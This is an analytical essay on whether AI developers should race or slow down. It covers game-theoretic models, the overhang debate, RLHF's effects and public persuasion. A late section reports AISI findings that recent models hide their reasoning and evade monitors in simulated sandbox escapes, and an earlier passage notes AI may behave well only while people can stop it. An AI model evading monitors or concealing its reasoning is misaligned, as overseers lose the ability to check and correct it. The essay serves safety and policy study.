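Someone who fears a 10% chance of a catastrophe, counted as a loss of 1,000, should hold back unless they are more than 92% sure that the rival will build. Two players who both see the risk this way could be content to hold back, or could both build because each had wrongly become certain that the other would. The dispute about racing is largely about whether the rival will build regardless and whether joining in adds to the danger.

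Grace suspected that once people thought of something as a race, they were too quick to assume the enemy would keep racing, even against its own interests, and that this felt to them like realism. She pointed out that countries with quite different cultures had adopted similar restrictions on many of the technologies she listed as examples of restraint. This is some evidence against assuming that a foreign government will always press ahead, though it does not show what China would do about AI.

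### A rival with worse values

Grace's friends made a more sophisticated case for racing. They agreed that nobody should race if winning meant everyone would die, but they thought there was at least a small chance of surviving an unaligned AI. They argued that if the other side was going to build one anyway, and the future would be a bit better under their own side's control, then racing was worth it because the whole future was at stake.

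Grace asked her friends whether it would be better to work on safety, which would help whoever won. They answered that the other side might not use their research and probably had worse values. Grace doubted that foreign values were much worse, because she thought any humans with a vast intelligence at their disposal had a similar chance of creating something close to a utopia. Her friends replied that the other side might be more foolish, and might use AI to "lock in" whatever poorly considered values it held at the time, permanently determining the future.

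The result was a spreadsheet with two players, Alice and Bob, who each divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The more effort Alice puts into capabilities relative to Bob, the more likely she is to build AGI first. Each player's own safety work, plus a fraction of the other's, makes their AI safer. The spreadsheet then calculates how likely each kind of future is, from utopia to extinction, and how good the outcome is on average. In a second version, the players choose how fast to go, and the amount of safety work is fixed in advance.

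Grace chose an example that sounds like a clear case for racing. In it, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. Alice is racing Bob, who puts everything into capabilities and nothing into safety. If Alice does the same, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if she puts everything into safety, she has no chance. It would also be worse for Bob to win, because even with an aligned AGI he has a 5% chance of ending up with a mediocre or slightly bad future instead of utopia, and if he locks in something mediocre, there is a 5% chance that it will be actively terrible. Bob's AI gets half the benefit of Alice's safety work.

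According to the spreadsheet, Alice should still put everything into safety. A rough calculation, simpler than Grace's, shows why. Suppose utopia by Alice's standards counts as 1, every other outcome counts as 0, and Bob spoils 5% of the good futures when he wins. If Alice races, the chance of avoiding both doom and a mediocre lock-in is 86%, whoever wins. Bob wins half the time, which lowers the average to about 84% of utopia. If Alice works only on safety, Bob certainly wins, but her work halves the danger from 14% to 7%. After Bob spoils 5% of the good futures, about 88% of utopia is left, which is more than Alice would get by racing.

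The assumption that Bob would use half of Alice's safety work is questionable, because a developer that spends nothing on safety may not bother, particularly if using the work takes time or money. In the rough calculation, racing becomes the better choice if Bob's AI gets less than about 16% of the benefit of Alice's work, or if he would spoil more than about 14% of good futures. Someone who expects a foreign rival to ignore safety research, or to waste a good part of the future, can therefore have a coherent reason to race.

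Grace thought her models were probably not very good, but better than the intuitions that made people want to race. She used them to show that the choice between speeding up and slowing down is not obvious, and that plausible changes in the numbers can change the answer. The models show this well, but they need so many numbers that they give little practical guidance to anyone who doesn't know them.

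### What the games leave out

Nobody knows which small improvement in AI will be fatal, which is a problem for these games as it is for the comparison to eating sand. A LessWrong commenter suggested that an arms race between developers becomes a suicide race once AI reaches some level of capability. The developers have only vague and very different ideas of where that level is, and they may be unable to convince one another. Each has a strong incentive to continue up to the point it considers dangerous, and with enough developers, at least one will misjudge where that point is.

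Suppose that ten developers each have a 10% chance of thinking the danger point is further away than it is. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will cross it. Real developers read much of the same research, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance. Still, the world could be unsafe even if a developer and most of its rivals were careful by their own standards. Grace's two players both know p, so they never face this problem.

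Another commenter thought that AI researchers and policymakers expected much larger gains from AI than her tables include. In the tables, AI creates no wealth: the lone builder's ten units come from the other player, and if both build and survive, each ends up one unit poorer. If a successful AI also brought each builder 100 units of new wealth, and a catastrophe meant a loss of 100, building alone would be worthwhile until p reached about 52%, rather than 8%. Up to about 49%, both players would also be better off if both built than if neither did, so they would not want even a perfectly enforced ban.

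This is a serious objection to the tables, but a less serious one to slowing AI, because a developer who waits can still build it later. With the same figures, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% would be worth ten units to each builder, or a tenth of the new wealth. Waiting would be worthwhile if it achieved that reduction and the benefits lost during the delay were worth less than ten units. A payoff table cannot show whether research during a delay would reduce the risk.

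The same commenter also thought rivals fear each other more than the tables show. Some people believe the danger of AI turning against humanity is smaller than the danger of a permanent Chinese dictatorship if democracies give up AI unilaterally. For them, losing the race is far worse than a loss of ten units. If it is a loss of 100, the same as a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a player whose rival will build anyway should join the race unless joining adds about 89 percentage points of risk. Anyone who thinks a rival's victory is as bad as extinction will therefore want to race in nearly any circumstances.

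### Competing by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had included this kind of hostility in a formal model well before Grace's essay. The three worked at or with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016. In their model, every team tries to build AI and chooses only how careful to be.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while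 one with an enmity of 1 thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If there are n equally careful teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. When one team lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth se to it, so its expected gain is εse/µ. Its expected loss is ε/n, because it wins 1/n of the time and a disaster is then more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

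In the model, having more teams makes each less careful, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Greater enmity also makes teams less careful, because it makes losing worse. A higher µ makes them more careful, because skimping on safety does less to help a team catch up with a much more capable one.

When µ is 2, the largest possible gap in capability matters twice as much as dropping every precaution, and their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

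| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information usually makes the race in their model more dangerous. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. More information is sometimes safer, for example when capability matters little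 and enmity is low. Full information can then be safer than letting each team know only its own capability.

The formula for the leader's safety partly supports the policy researchers who wanted one team to be comfortably ahead. Slowing only that team would shrink its lead and make it less careful. Slowing the teams behind it would increase the lead, and merging the two closest teams would also help. Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers, joint projects and building trust between nations. They also noted that secrecy about capabilities, which often reduces risk in their model, can make trust harder to build.

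In their model, the harmful information is about who is ahead. The teams already know exactly how likely their AI is to fail, so the result is not an argument against telling developers about the dangers of AI. Somebody always builds the AI in the model, so it also cannot represent Grace's preferred outcome. It is therefore more useful for deciding how to make a race safer than whether people could stop one.

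### The minefield and the pause

On the day Grace's essay appeared, Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, described the choice facing a company close to building extremely powerful AI. The company may cause a global catastrophe if it hurries, but if it waits too long, somebody less cautious may cause one instead. He compared this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the runners. He argued that the dangers are hard to detect because an AI system may behave well only while people can stop it.

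Karnofsky divided developers and governments into cautious and incautious ones. He hoped that the cautious ones together would always be powerful enough to prevent the others from causing a catastrophe. They would probably need powerful AI of their own to do this, for example to find security holes, assess risks or watch for dangerous projects. He thought that if they gave up AI development entirely, the incautious would probably end up with the stronger systems. He therefore assumed that some rivals would build AI regardless, and that a careful developer who joined them could reduce the danger.

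Karnofsky did not think this meant everyone should go as fast as possible. He imagined two companies that would both like to move slowly, but hurry only because each fears that the other will get there first and be less careful. They are in much the same position as the players in Grace's coordination game. He suggested that they make a deal, anything from sharing safety research to a merger, though they would have to avoid breaking competition law. He also wanted developers to share safety methods widely while withholding details that would help incautious rivals catch up.

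Better tests could help when developers disagree about where the danger point is, by showing whether a system is dangerous. Karnofsky hoped that leading companies would promise not to build or deploy systems that failed such tests, that newer companies would feel pressure to do the same, and that governments would later turn the promises into regulations and treaties. Governments might then look for secret AI projects much as the United States looks for signs of nuclear weapons programmes. He expected all this to be difficult even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. If making a powerful system safe took only 10% more effort, some of the many developers might still not do it.

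Each developer would also have to judge whether its own system was less dangerous than those others were about to release. Karnofsky warned that a company could easily persuade itself that its systems were safer and that it should go ahead. In the extended version of Grace's game, this is a mistake about q that a developer has a strong motive to make if it wants to win.

Earlier that month, Rob Bensinger had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the careful companies in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, was mostly paraphrasing his colleague Nate Soares. Soares thought DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory should all pause their capabilities work, or at least stop publishing it. Ideally, he thought, the whole world would stop until people understood alignment better. He did not think that was possible,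 but he believed any one company could do good by pausing even if no other company did.

Bensinger reported that Soares thought OpenAI took the danger about as seriously as DeepMind did, perhaps slightly less seriously than Anthropic, and more seriously than most other large developers. But Soares thought they were all so far from being safe enough that these differences mattered little compared with the harm they did by bringing AGI closer. In his view, starting a slightly more careful company would not make up for adding another company to the race.

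Soares thought that a company which paused would give everyone more time, partly because it would stop publishing results that others could use. A reader of the essay added that even announcing that something is possible, without explaining how, can help other researchers do it. Grace's tables cannot represent this extra time because her game does not include dates. In her suicide race, a player who holds back while the other builds saves one unit and is destroyed anyway. Soares wanted a pause rather than a permanent ban, since he thought humanity would lose nearly all the value of its future if it never built AGI.

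Karnofsky and Soares disagreed mainly about whether careful developers make the world safer by taking part. Neither essay estimates the effect. OpenAI's history is the most obvious evidence from before 2022, and it supports Soares if Alexander was right that the company probably started the race its founders feared. But one company is limited evidence, and nobody can observe what DeepMind and other rivals would have done if OpenAI had never existed.

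### Racing when there is no prize

*Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) gave a simpler reason why AI development is unlike a traditional arms race. In an arms race, one side can in theory pull ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigned that year for a pause in AI development, called AI development a "suicide race".

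Many people found this hard to accept because AI companies were clearly racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replied that people can race without being in a situation that rewards racing. She imagined a room full of chess champions playing fiercely while all the prizes went to the winners at checkers. Their playing would not make it a chess tournament. She also compared AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can get one. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing other cities pull in theirs is a poor reason to want the biggest one.

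The distinction matters because developers use the race to justify imposing great risks on other people and not trying to agree on restraint with rivals, who supposedly have every incentive to carry on. Both justifications require developers to have the incentives of a race, not just to act as if they were in one. But a developer's behaviour is still evidence about what it will do next, and a developer that expects a rival to build because it wrongly believes it is in a race may have good reason to build too. A company's leaders may also have different incentives from everyone else, because they can enjoy the money and fame of being ahead for years before any catastrophe, while the rest of the world shares the risk.

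A race also needs a prize that latecomers cannot easily get. Alexander argued in 2023 that electricity, cars and computers were not races in this sense, since most countries eventually had all of them. One of his readers objected that America led in cars for decades, through two world wars, and that the German army still relied heavily on horses in the second. Others answered that Germany had less industry and little oil, so inventing a better car sooner might not have helped it much. A temporary lead can matter a great deal if a war comes while it lasts, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the wealth and industry that produced it.

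One LessWrong commenter found it very odd that Grace discussed arms races using invented payoffs and left out the most obvious precedent, the Manhattan Project. Its physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and they continued their work. This is evidence that people who believe they are in a race will accept some risk of extinction. However, the physicists could calculate that the atmosphere would almost certainly not ignite, and AI developers have no comparable calculation.

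The physicists were also wrong about their rival. Many had joined the project because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, but by the end of 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he heard this. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

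## Whether slowing AI early would make it safer

Delaying AI would be pointless if it were just as dangerous afterward. Grace thought the extra time would probably help, but some of her readers, who also feared extinction, thought slowing AI in 2022 could leave the world worse off.

### What an extra year could bring

Grace accepted, for the sake of argument, Yudkowsky's premise that huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, but she thought even that could be worth a lot. Safety and policy researchers make some progress every year. Relations between governments change often, so if the main danger is that certain countries cannot cooperate, each extra year gives them another chance. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020, and if the public comes to support slowing AI during a one-year delay, that may lead to a longer one. She also thought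 it better to face doom in two years than today, since unpredictable events in the meantime might help.

She added that a one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, of which people would need to spend only a tiny part well. If one person in a million did so, the world would gain 8,000 person-years of useful work, which would take the 300 or so alignment researchers of 2022 about 27 years. But nearly everyone would spend the extra year as they spend any other, so a more cautious estimate counts only people who already work on the problem. Even that estimate may be higher than the 2022 figure suggests, because the extra year comes at the end, when the field may have grown. If the field doubles every five years, delaying AGI from year ten to year eleven gains about 1,200 person-years of research instead of 300.

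Waiting also has a downside if, as Nick Beckstead argued in 2015, advanced AI could help humanity deal with other catastrophes. Suppose those catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of happening each year. A five-year delay would then add about half a percentage point of risk, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by more than that. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 10% might expect modest progress in safety research to reduce it by that much, but someone who puts it at 1% would need the delay to halve it.

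Other people feared that a halt would never end and that humanity would never reach space. Grace found this so wild that she thought she must be missing some of the reasoning. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave part of that reasoning when she argued against a pause in 2023. She thought enforcing a worldwide halt would need powerful global institutions, which might turn into a permanent tyranny. Her worry applies to the most extreme form of slowing AI, not to milder steps such as a company publishing less.

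### How an overhang builds up

Rohin Shah of DeepMind gave the overhang as his first reason for doubting that delay would help. An overhang can include better chips, more efficient algorithms, and money that companies save while a rule forbids larger training runs.

How much a delay achieves depends on how many chips and better algorithms build up during it. Suppose the effective computing power behind the largest AI system, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows tenfold every two years, and systems become dangerous at 1,000 times today's level. Suppose also that governments ban anything larger than today's systems for four years, then lift the ban all at once.

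| What builds up during the ban | Jump when the ban ends | Dangerous systems arrive | Years with systems stronger than today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | None | Year 6 | 6 |
| Nothing | None | Year 10 | 6 |
| Half the usual growth | 10-fold | Year 8 | 4 |
| All the usual growth | 100-fold | Year 6 | 2 |

If all the growth that would usually happen during the ban builds up, the ban gains no time, and safety researchers lose four of the six years in which they could have studied stronger systems. If half of it builds up, the ban gains two years, but researchers still lose two years with stronger systems.

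The example probably exaggerates how suddenly companies could catch up. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had worked with Grace on her survey of AI researchers, wrote in 2023 that a company cannot simply decide to spend a billion dollars on computing power, though he did not fully understand why. Governments could also lift a ban in stages. Belrose doubted they would, because she expected the end of a pause to become a political fight in which the state of safety research would hardly matter.

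Shah worried that a delay would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because the world would have more chips for it to run on and more efficient algorithms for it to use. He compared this to a saying in the community that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Lifting a ban gradually would not solve this, because the chips would exist whether or not anybody trained models on them. Restricting chip production, as Grace had suggested, would do more.

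His second reason, that limits would bind careful companies most, matters even if the overhang is small. Suppose a careful company would build AGI in year six and a careless one in year eight. If a two-year delay affects only the careful company, everyone gets two more years to prepare, but the careful company loses its whole lead.

Shah's third reason, that his own effort was better spent on alignment, has little bearing on whether a delay would be useful. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave what he saw as the strongest arguments for and against slowing AI. He was troubled by ways things could go wrong but did not see very strong reasons to expect a terrible outcome. Someone with that view has more to lose from a delay that goes badly than Yudkowsky does.

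### Christiano and human ratings

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published a month after Grace's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) used the overhang argument to defend his own past work. From 2017 to 2020, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, which later used it to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, people first compare or score a model's answers. Developers then train a second model to predict those ratings, so that they don't have to ask a person about every answer, and adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. This method rewards answers that look good to the raters, including some that are bad.

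Critics in the AI safety community said that RLHF had made AI more useful and profitable, and so had brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also thought that avoiding RLHF to slow AI would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Companies would have spent less at first but increased their spending faster later.

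For this reason, he thought it would be significantly better if the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. If the richest companies could raise $100 billion, their next system could then be at most ten times as expensive, rather than a hundred times. He thought these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of the slower progress.

Christiano's "most" still leaves some benefit, and he was discussing one technique that he expected others to adopt sooner or later, so his argument is weaker against measures that would slow the whole field for many years. A commenter later warned against reading him as saying that people should speed up AI to prevent an overhang. The commenter took him to mean that the smaller overhang makes the side effects of some safety research less bad than they look, but that the research still needs some other benefit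 to be worth doing.

Oliver Habryka thought Christiano had badly underestimated the side effects. He argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less famous GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano replied that ChatGPT's success owed more to its chat format and ease of use than to RLHF. He also said that people had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3, and that they would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

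If Christiano was right about this, there was an overhang of the first kind between 2020 and 2022. Models improved while most people paid little attention, and then investors reacted suddenly. This is some evidence that the mechanism is real. But it cannot show whether things would have been safer if people had paid attention sooner, because that would also have started the race between Google and Microsoft sooner.

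### Time now and time near the end

Grace had listed several arguments for letting AI go fast for now. One was that steady progress might be safer, because nobody could get far ahead and people would have a more accurate idea of what AI could do. Another was that safety researchers might learn more from advanced systems, so developers who could delay only for a limited time should save the delay for later. A third was that something like the money available for chips might limit AI in the long run, in which case going fast now would use up room for growth and force companies to go slower later. AGI would then arrive at the same time, but researchers would have longer with systems that were advanced and not yet catastrophic. She found all three plausible and thought they "could basically all go either way".

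One LessWrong commenter took the second argument further and wanted to make preparing for a later slowdown the main goal. The commenter guessed that a year with quite advanced AI might be ten times as useful to safety researchers as a year with the AI of 2022, because they could test their ideas on the more advanced systems and would know better which kinds of system mattered. The commenter also expected more support for a slowdown after a warning shot.

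A year of research with today's systems counts as one unit here, and a year with stronger systems counts as ten. With the commenter's guess, the researchers in the earlier example would have 60 units before dangerous systems arrive if there were no ban. An early four-year ban would raise this to 64 if no growth built up during the ban, but reduce it to 44 if half the usual growth did. A four-year halt just before systems become dangerous would raise it to 100.

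The result depends heavily on the guess about how much growth builds up. If half the usual growth does, an early ban helps whenever a year with stronger systems is worth less than two years with today's. The commenter mentioned that a year with stronger systems might not be worth much more than a year with today's, because researchers may have to discard bad theories and develop better ones in sequence, in which case hiring more people could not make up for a late start. The commenter doubted this because, in their admittedly patchy knowledge of the history of science, better theories had needed a lot of evidence as well as time.

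A late halt is also riskier to end. In the example, a tenfold jump after the early ban produces systems at one hundredth of the dangerous level, while the same jump after a late halt produces systems at ten times that level. A late halt therefore needs either a working solution by the time it ends or a very gradual return to growth.

In his 2023 "Slowing AI" posts, Stein-Perlman treated time now and time near the end as separate quantities, because the same action can increase one and reduce the other. He gave the example of a company that would normally increase its training compute tenfold each year but is limited to doubling it. After two years, it uses one twenty-fifth of the compute it otherwise would have. If the limit then disappears and the company can expand fast enough, its compute will grow more than tenfold a year until it has largely caught up. He did not expect it to catch up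 completely, because some of its normal growth would have come from earlier successes. In contrast, persuading companies to publish less would slow AI both now and later.

Stein-Perlman thought that delaying powerful AI would be good, other things being equal. But he warned that a measure's side effects could matter more than the delay, especially if it held back safer companies or brought more competitors close to the lead. He was less sure than the commenter that slowing AI would be easier shortly before powerful AI arrived. More people would recognise the danger by then, but the industry would also have more money and momentum, and people outside the safety community would have more influence over it.

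He also pointed out that a large overhang already existed without any delay. In April 2023 he put the cost of a language model's final training run at about $40 million, when the largest technology companies were worth around $1 trillion. He expected companies to reduce this gap by spending much more. That supports Christiano's view that fast spending uses up an overhang, but the same spending also makes systems more powerful sooner.

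Some of the benefits Grace hoped for don't depend on when the delay happens. A two-year delay in AGI gives governments and the public two more years to change their minds, whether companies slow down early or late. The timing matters mainly for research that needs advanced models.

### Research before there were capable models

Belrose thought that nearly all useful alignment research needs the most advanced models. She argued that researchers make progress by observing how a system behaves, correcting it and trying again. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

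Her evidence was the years before GPT-3, which she called the last "pause". Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments. She noted that MIRI had since admitted failure, and that many people now considered Stuart Russell's work on machines that infer their users' goals mostly irrelevant to modern AI. She expected that during another pause, plausible but false ideas would again become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

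This describes much early alignment research reasonably well, but that period is a poor test of a pause because few people worked on alignment then, and they had little money. If a pause had begun in 2023, researchers would have had GPT-4 to study, which is far more than anyone had in 2015.

The history of RLHF, one of Belrose's main examples of success, supports both sides. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, and he and his colleagues had it working in 2017, before there were capable language models. When he tried it on language that year, the results were not promising enough to pursue. His colleagues completed their first RLHF project on language in 2019, using better models. Researchers had found a useful method during Belrose's "pause", but they needed stronger models to apply it to language.

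*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* makes a similar reply to the claim that alignment needs more advanced AI. It argues that people have put so little effort into theoretical work on alignment that nobody knows how far theory could go. If researchers turned out to need stronger models, governments could end the pause and let capabilities increase slowly. Belrose would answer by pointing to the overhang. She calculated that chips' performance per dollar had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate would increase 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Better chips would also make existing models more capable by letting them try more ideas and check their own work.

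David Manheim complained that nobody was proposing a short pause followed by no limits. He wanted a temporary measure to lead to permanent international rules. Belrose replied that the rules might never come, and that a pause that failed to lead to them could be worse than no pause.

A reader of Grace's essay had made a stronger version of Belrose's claim, doubting that anyone could make progress on alignment without potentially dangerous AGIs to experiment on. Another reader answered that someone could have the code for a deceptive, power-seeking AGI and still not know how to write a safe one, and that it might even be very hard to tell which kind a given system was.

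### How much comes from algorithms

The size of an overhang depends partly on how much progress better algorithms can bring without more computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. If most of that gain were available at any scale, a limit on computing power would be much less effective at slowing AI, because researchers could keep making more capable systems within the limit.

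Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that small models had gained far less. They removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to do equally well. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times more efficient. From other studies, they estimated that the untested improvements added less than another factor of ten, for a total gain of under 100 times for small models.

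They attributed most of the rest to two changes that help more as models grow. The more important was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The other change was a new rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training data. Together, the two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

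The scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a limit on training runs would hold back AI more than many people had assumed. They also count against the view of one reader of Grace's essay, who thought a single home graphics card could probably train a model as good as GPT-3. However, the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers set by training), while GPT-3 has 175 billion, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to reach the scale that matters for AGI.

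If a limit works well for this reason, the jump when it ends could be larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which is about AI systems that do AI research, offers a simple model of an extreme case. Capability is algorithms multiplied by computing power, but better algorithms help only until they reach the same level as computing power. Suppose both are at 10, so capability is 100. If researchers raise algorithms to 50 during a ban that holds computing power at 10, capability stays at 100. When the ban ends and computing power reaches 50, capability rises to 2,500. If algorithms had stayed at 10, it would have risen only to 500.

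*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another reading of the historical record. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. During a ban, they might look for algorithms that suit small models instead, and some progress would then continue despite the limit.

Estimates of the yearly rate leave even more room for disagreement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used two generations of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how quickly algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Its central estimates range from fourfold to eightfold reductions a year, and one of the fourfold estimates has a range of one to ten. Over a four-year ban, a fourfold yearly gain would compound to 256-fold, while that range allows anything from no gain to 10,000-fold. Chips improving at Belrose's rate would triple the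 total gain. The paper had too little data to test whether the rate of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

All these figures come from years when computing power grew quickly, so none of them measures what researchers would discover during a halt. They would probably discover less with less computing power for experiments. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* therefore proposes limiting the overhang by capping the computing power that AI companies use for internal research, with a progressive tax below the cap and a separate limit on individual training runs in case companies evade the other rules.

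### Whether safety research has kept up

Since 2022, safety researchers have had several generations of the capable models that Christiano and Belrose thought they needed, but their work has still not kept up in some important areas. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most capable systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a system. A rule that only delayed releases would do little about those risks.

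Two months later AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. AISI reported that recent models solve more hard problems without writing down their reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI had warned in May that oversight was likely to erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in the technical paper behind the December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

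In 2023, Belrose wrote that alignment research was doing well and that it was hard to imagine GPT-4 being substantially more aligned. AISI later wrote that "alignment is not solved", pointing to recent incidents, including one during its own testing. Belrose may have been right about GPT-4, but those incidents make it harder to believe that safety research will keep pace just because researchers have stronger models to study.

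A delay in 2022 would not necessarily have helped. AISI could discover these problems only by testing models that had them, and testing the models of 2022 could not have revealed how well later ones would hide their reasoning. An early delay might have postponed both the problems and their discovery. A delay a few years later would have given researchers more time to study models that were capable enough to be useful to test but still wrote down more of their reasoning, which made them easier to monitor. But choosing that moment would have required knowing how long it would last, and AISI's researchers underestimated how fast some of the decline would come, even though they expected it.

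## Whether companies, governments and the public could be persuaded

Even a well-timed delay would need companies or governments willing to carry it out. Many people in the AI safety community doubted that outsiders would ever be willing, because they thought only an intellectual elite could follow the argument that AI is dangerous. They already struggled to convince professors on Twitter, and assumed they could not convince the general public or foreign governments. Grace answered that "convincing people doesn't seem that hard".

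### Conversations with strangers

Part of Grace's evidence came from her own conversations. She could not remember ever having trouble discussing the danger of AI with a stranger, and before the pandemic she had often raised it with Uber drivers. A make-up artist at Sephora ranted to her at length about advanced AI. A driver in Santiago agreed with her excitedly and had a copy of *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah Harari's book on the future of humanity, open on the front seat. These people's fears seemed to her closer to AI agents killing everyone than to biased algorithms.

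She thought most people had never heard the arguments that convinced the safety community. Many probably assumed that somebody had programmed modern AI systems. They might worry more if they knew that developers start with random connections and adjust them a vast number of times, without understanding the result. To her knowledge, neither Nick Bostrom nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had written a compelling, accessible case that took under two hours to read, but they had persuaded plenty of people. She suspected that the immovable sceptics were mostly intellectuals in circles close to the safety community. She had little confidence in this, and warned that China might be different.

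Her readers' experiences varied widely. Jeroen_W commented on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Grace's essay that friends and family thought the idea was crazy whenever it came up. A LessWrong user who had mostly talked to Russians and other Europeans said almost all their attempts to persuade people had failed, and wondered whether people around San Francisco were unusually receptive. Another user said that more than half of the people they spoke to at parties in Britain took the danger seriously after one conversation. This user asked about the other person's interests first and had short answers ready for the first few objections.

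People give up nothing by agreeing with a stranger at a party, so even a high success rate would be weak evidence of what they would give up. Another LessWrong user pointed out that it is also very easy to convince people that aliens visit the Earth or that lottery tickets are worth buying. Many people who say they believe in the danger may not really expect it. This user also thought people find it easier to see that advanced AI would be important than that it would be dangerous, so persuading them could make matters worse. The user's example was OpenAI, whose founders had at first hoped to make AGI available to everybody.

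Grace also guessed that a campaign might not have to reach many people. She thought there would be "a decent slow-down" if the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies came to see the danger as a massive problem that deserved priority, though she said she had little evidence. A LessWrong reader replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had clearly considered the question already and had shown their conclusions by their actions. The reader added that after them, somebody would have to convince Meta, Mistral, Cohere and a dozen companies that wanted to replace OpenAI.

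In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies went on to build much more powerful systems. This was only a partial test of persuasion, because Grace wanted leaders who would put the danger ahead of other aims, which is more than signing a statement. But it shows that the head of a company can publicly accept that AI might kill everyone and still keep building it.

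### What AI researchers told the surveys

Grace's strongest evidence that people outside the safety community took the danger seriously was a survey that her group, AI Impacts, ran in the summer of 2022. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,300 researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (about 17%) answered. In one question, AI Impacts asked them to give probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five possible long-run effects of advanced AI. These ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median probability given for extremely bad was 5%.

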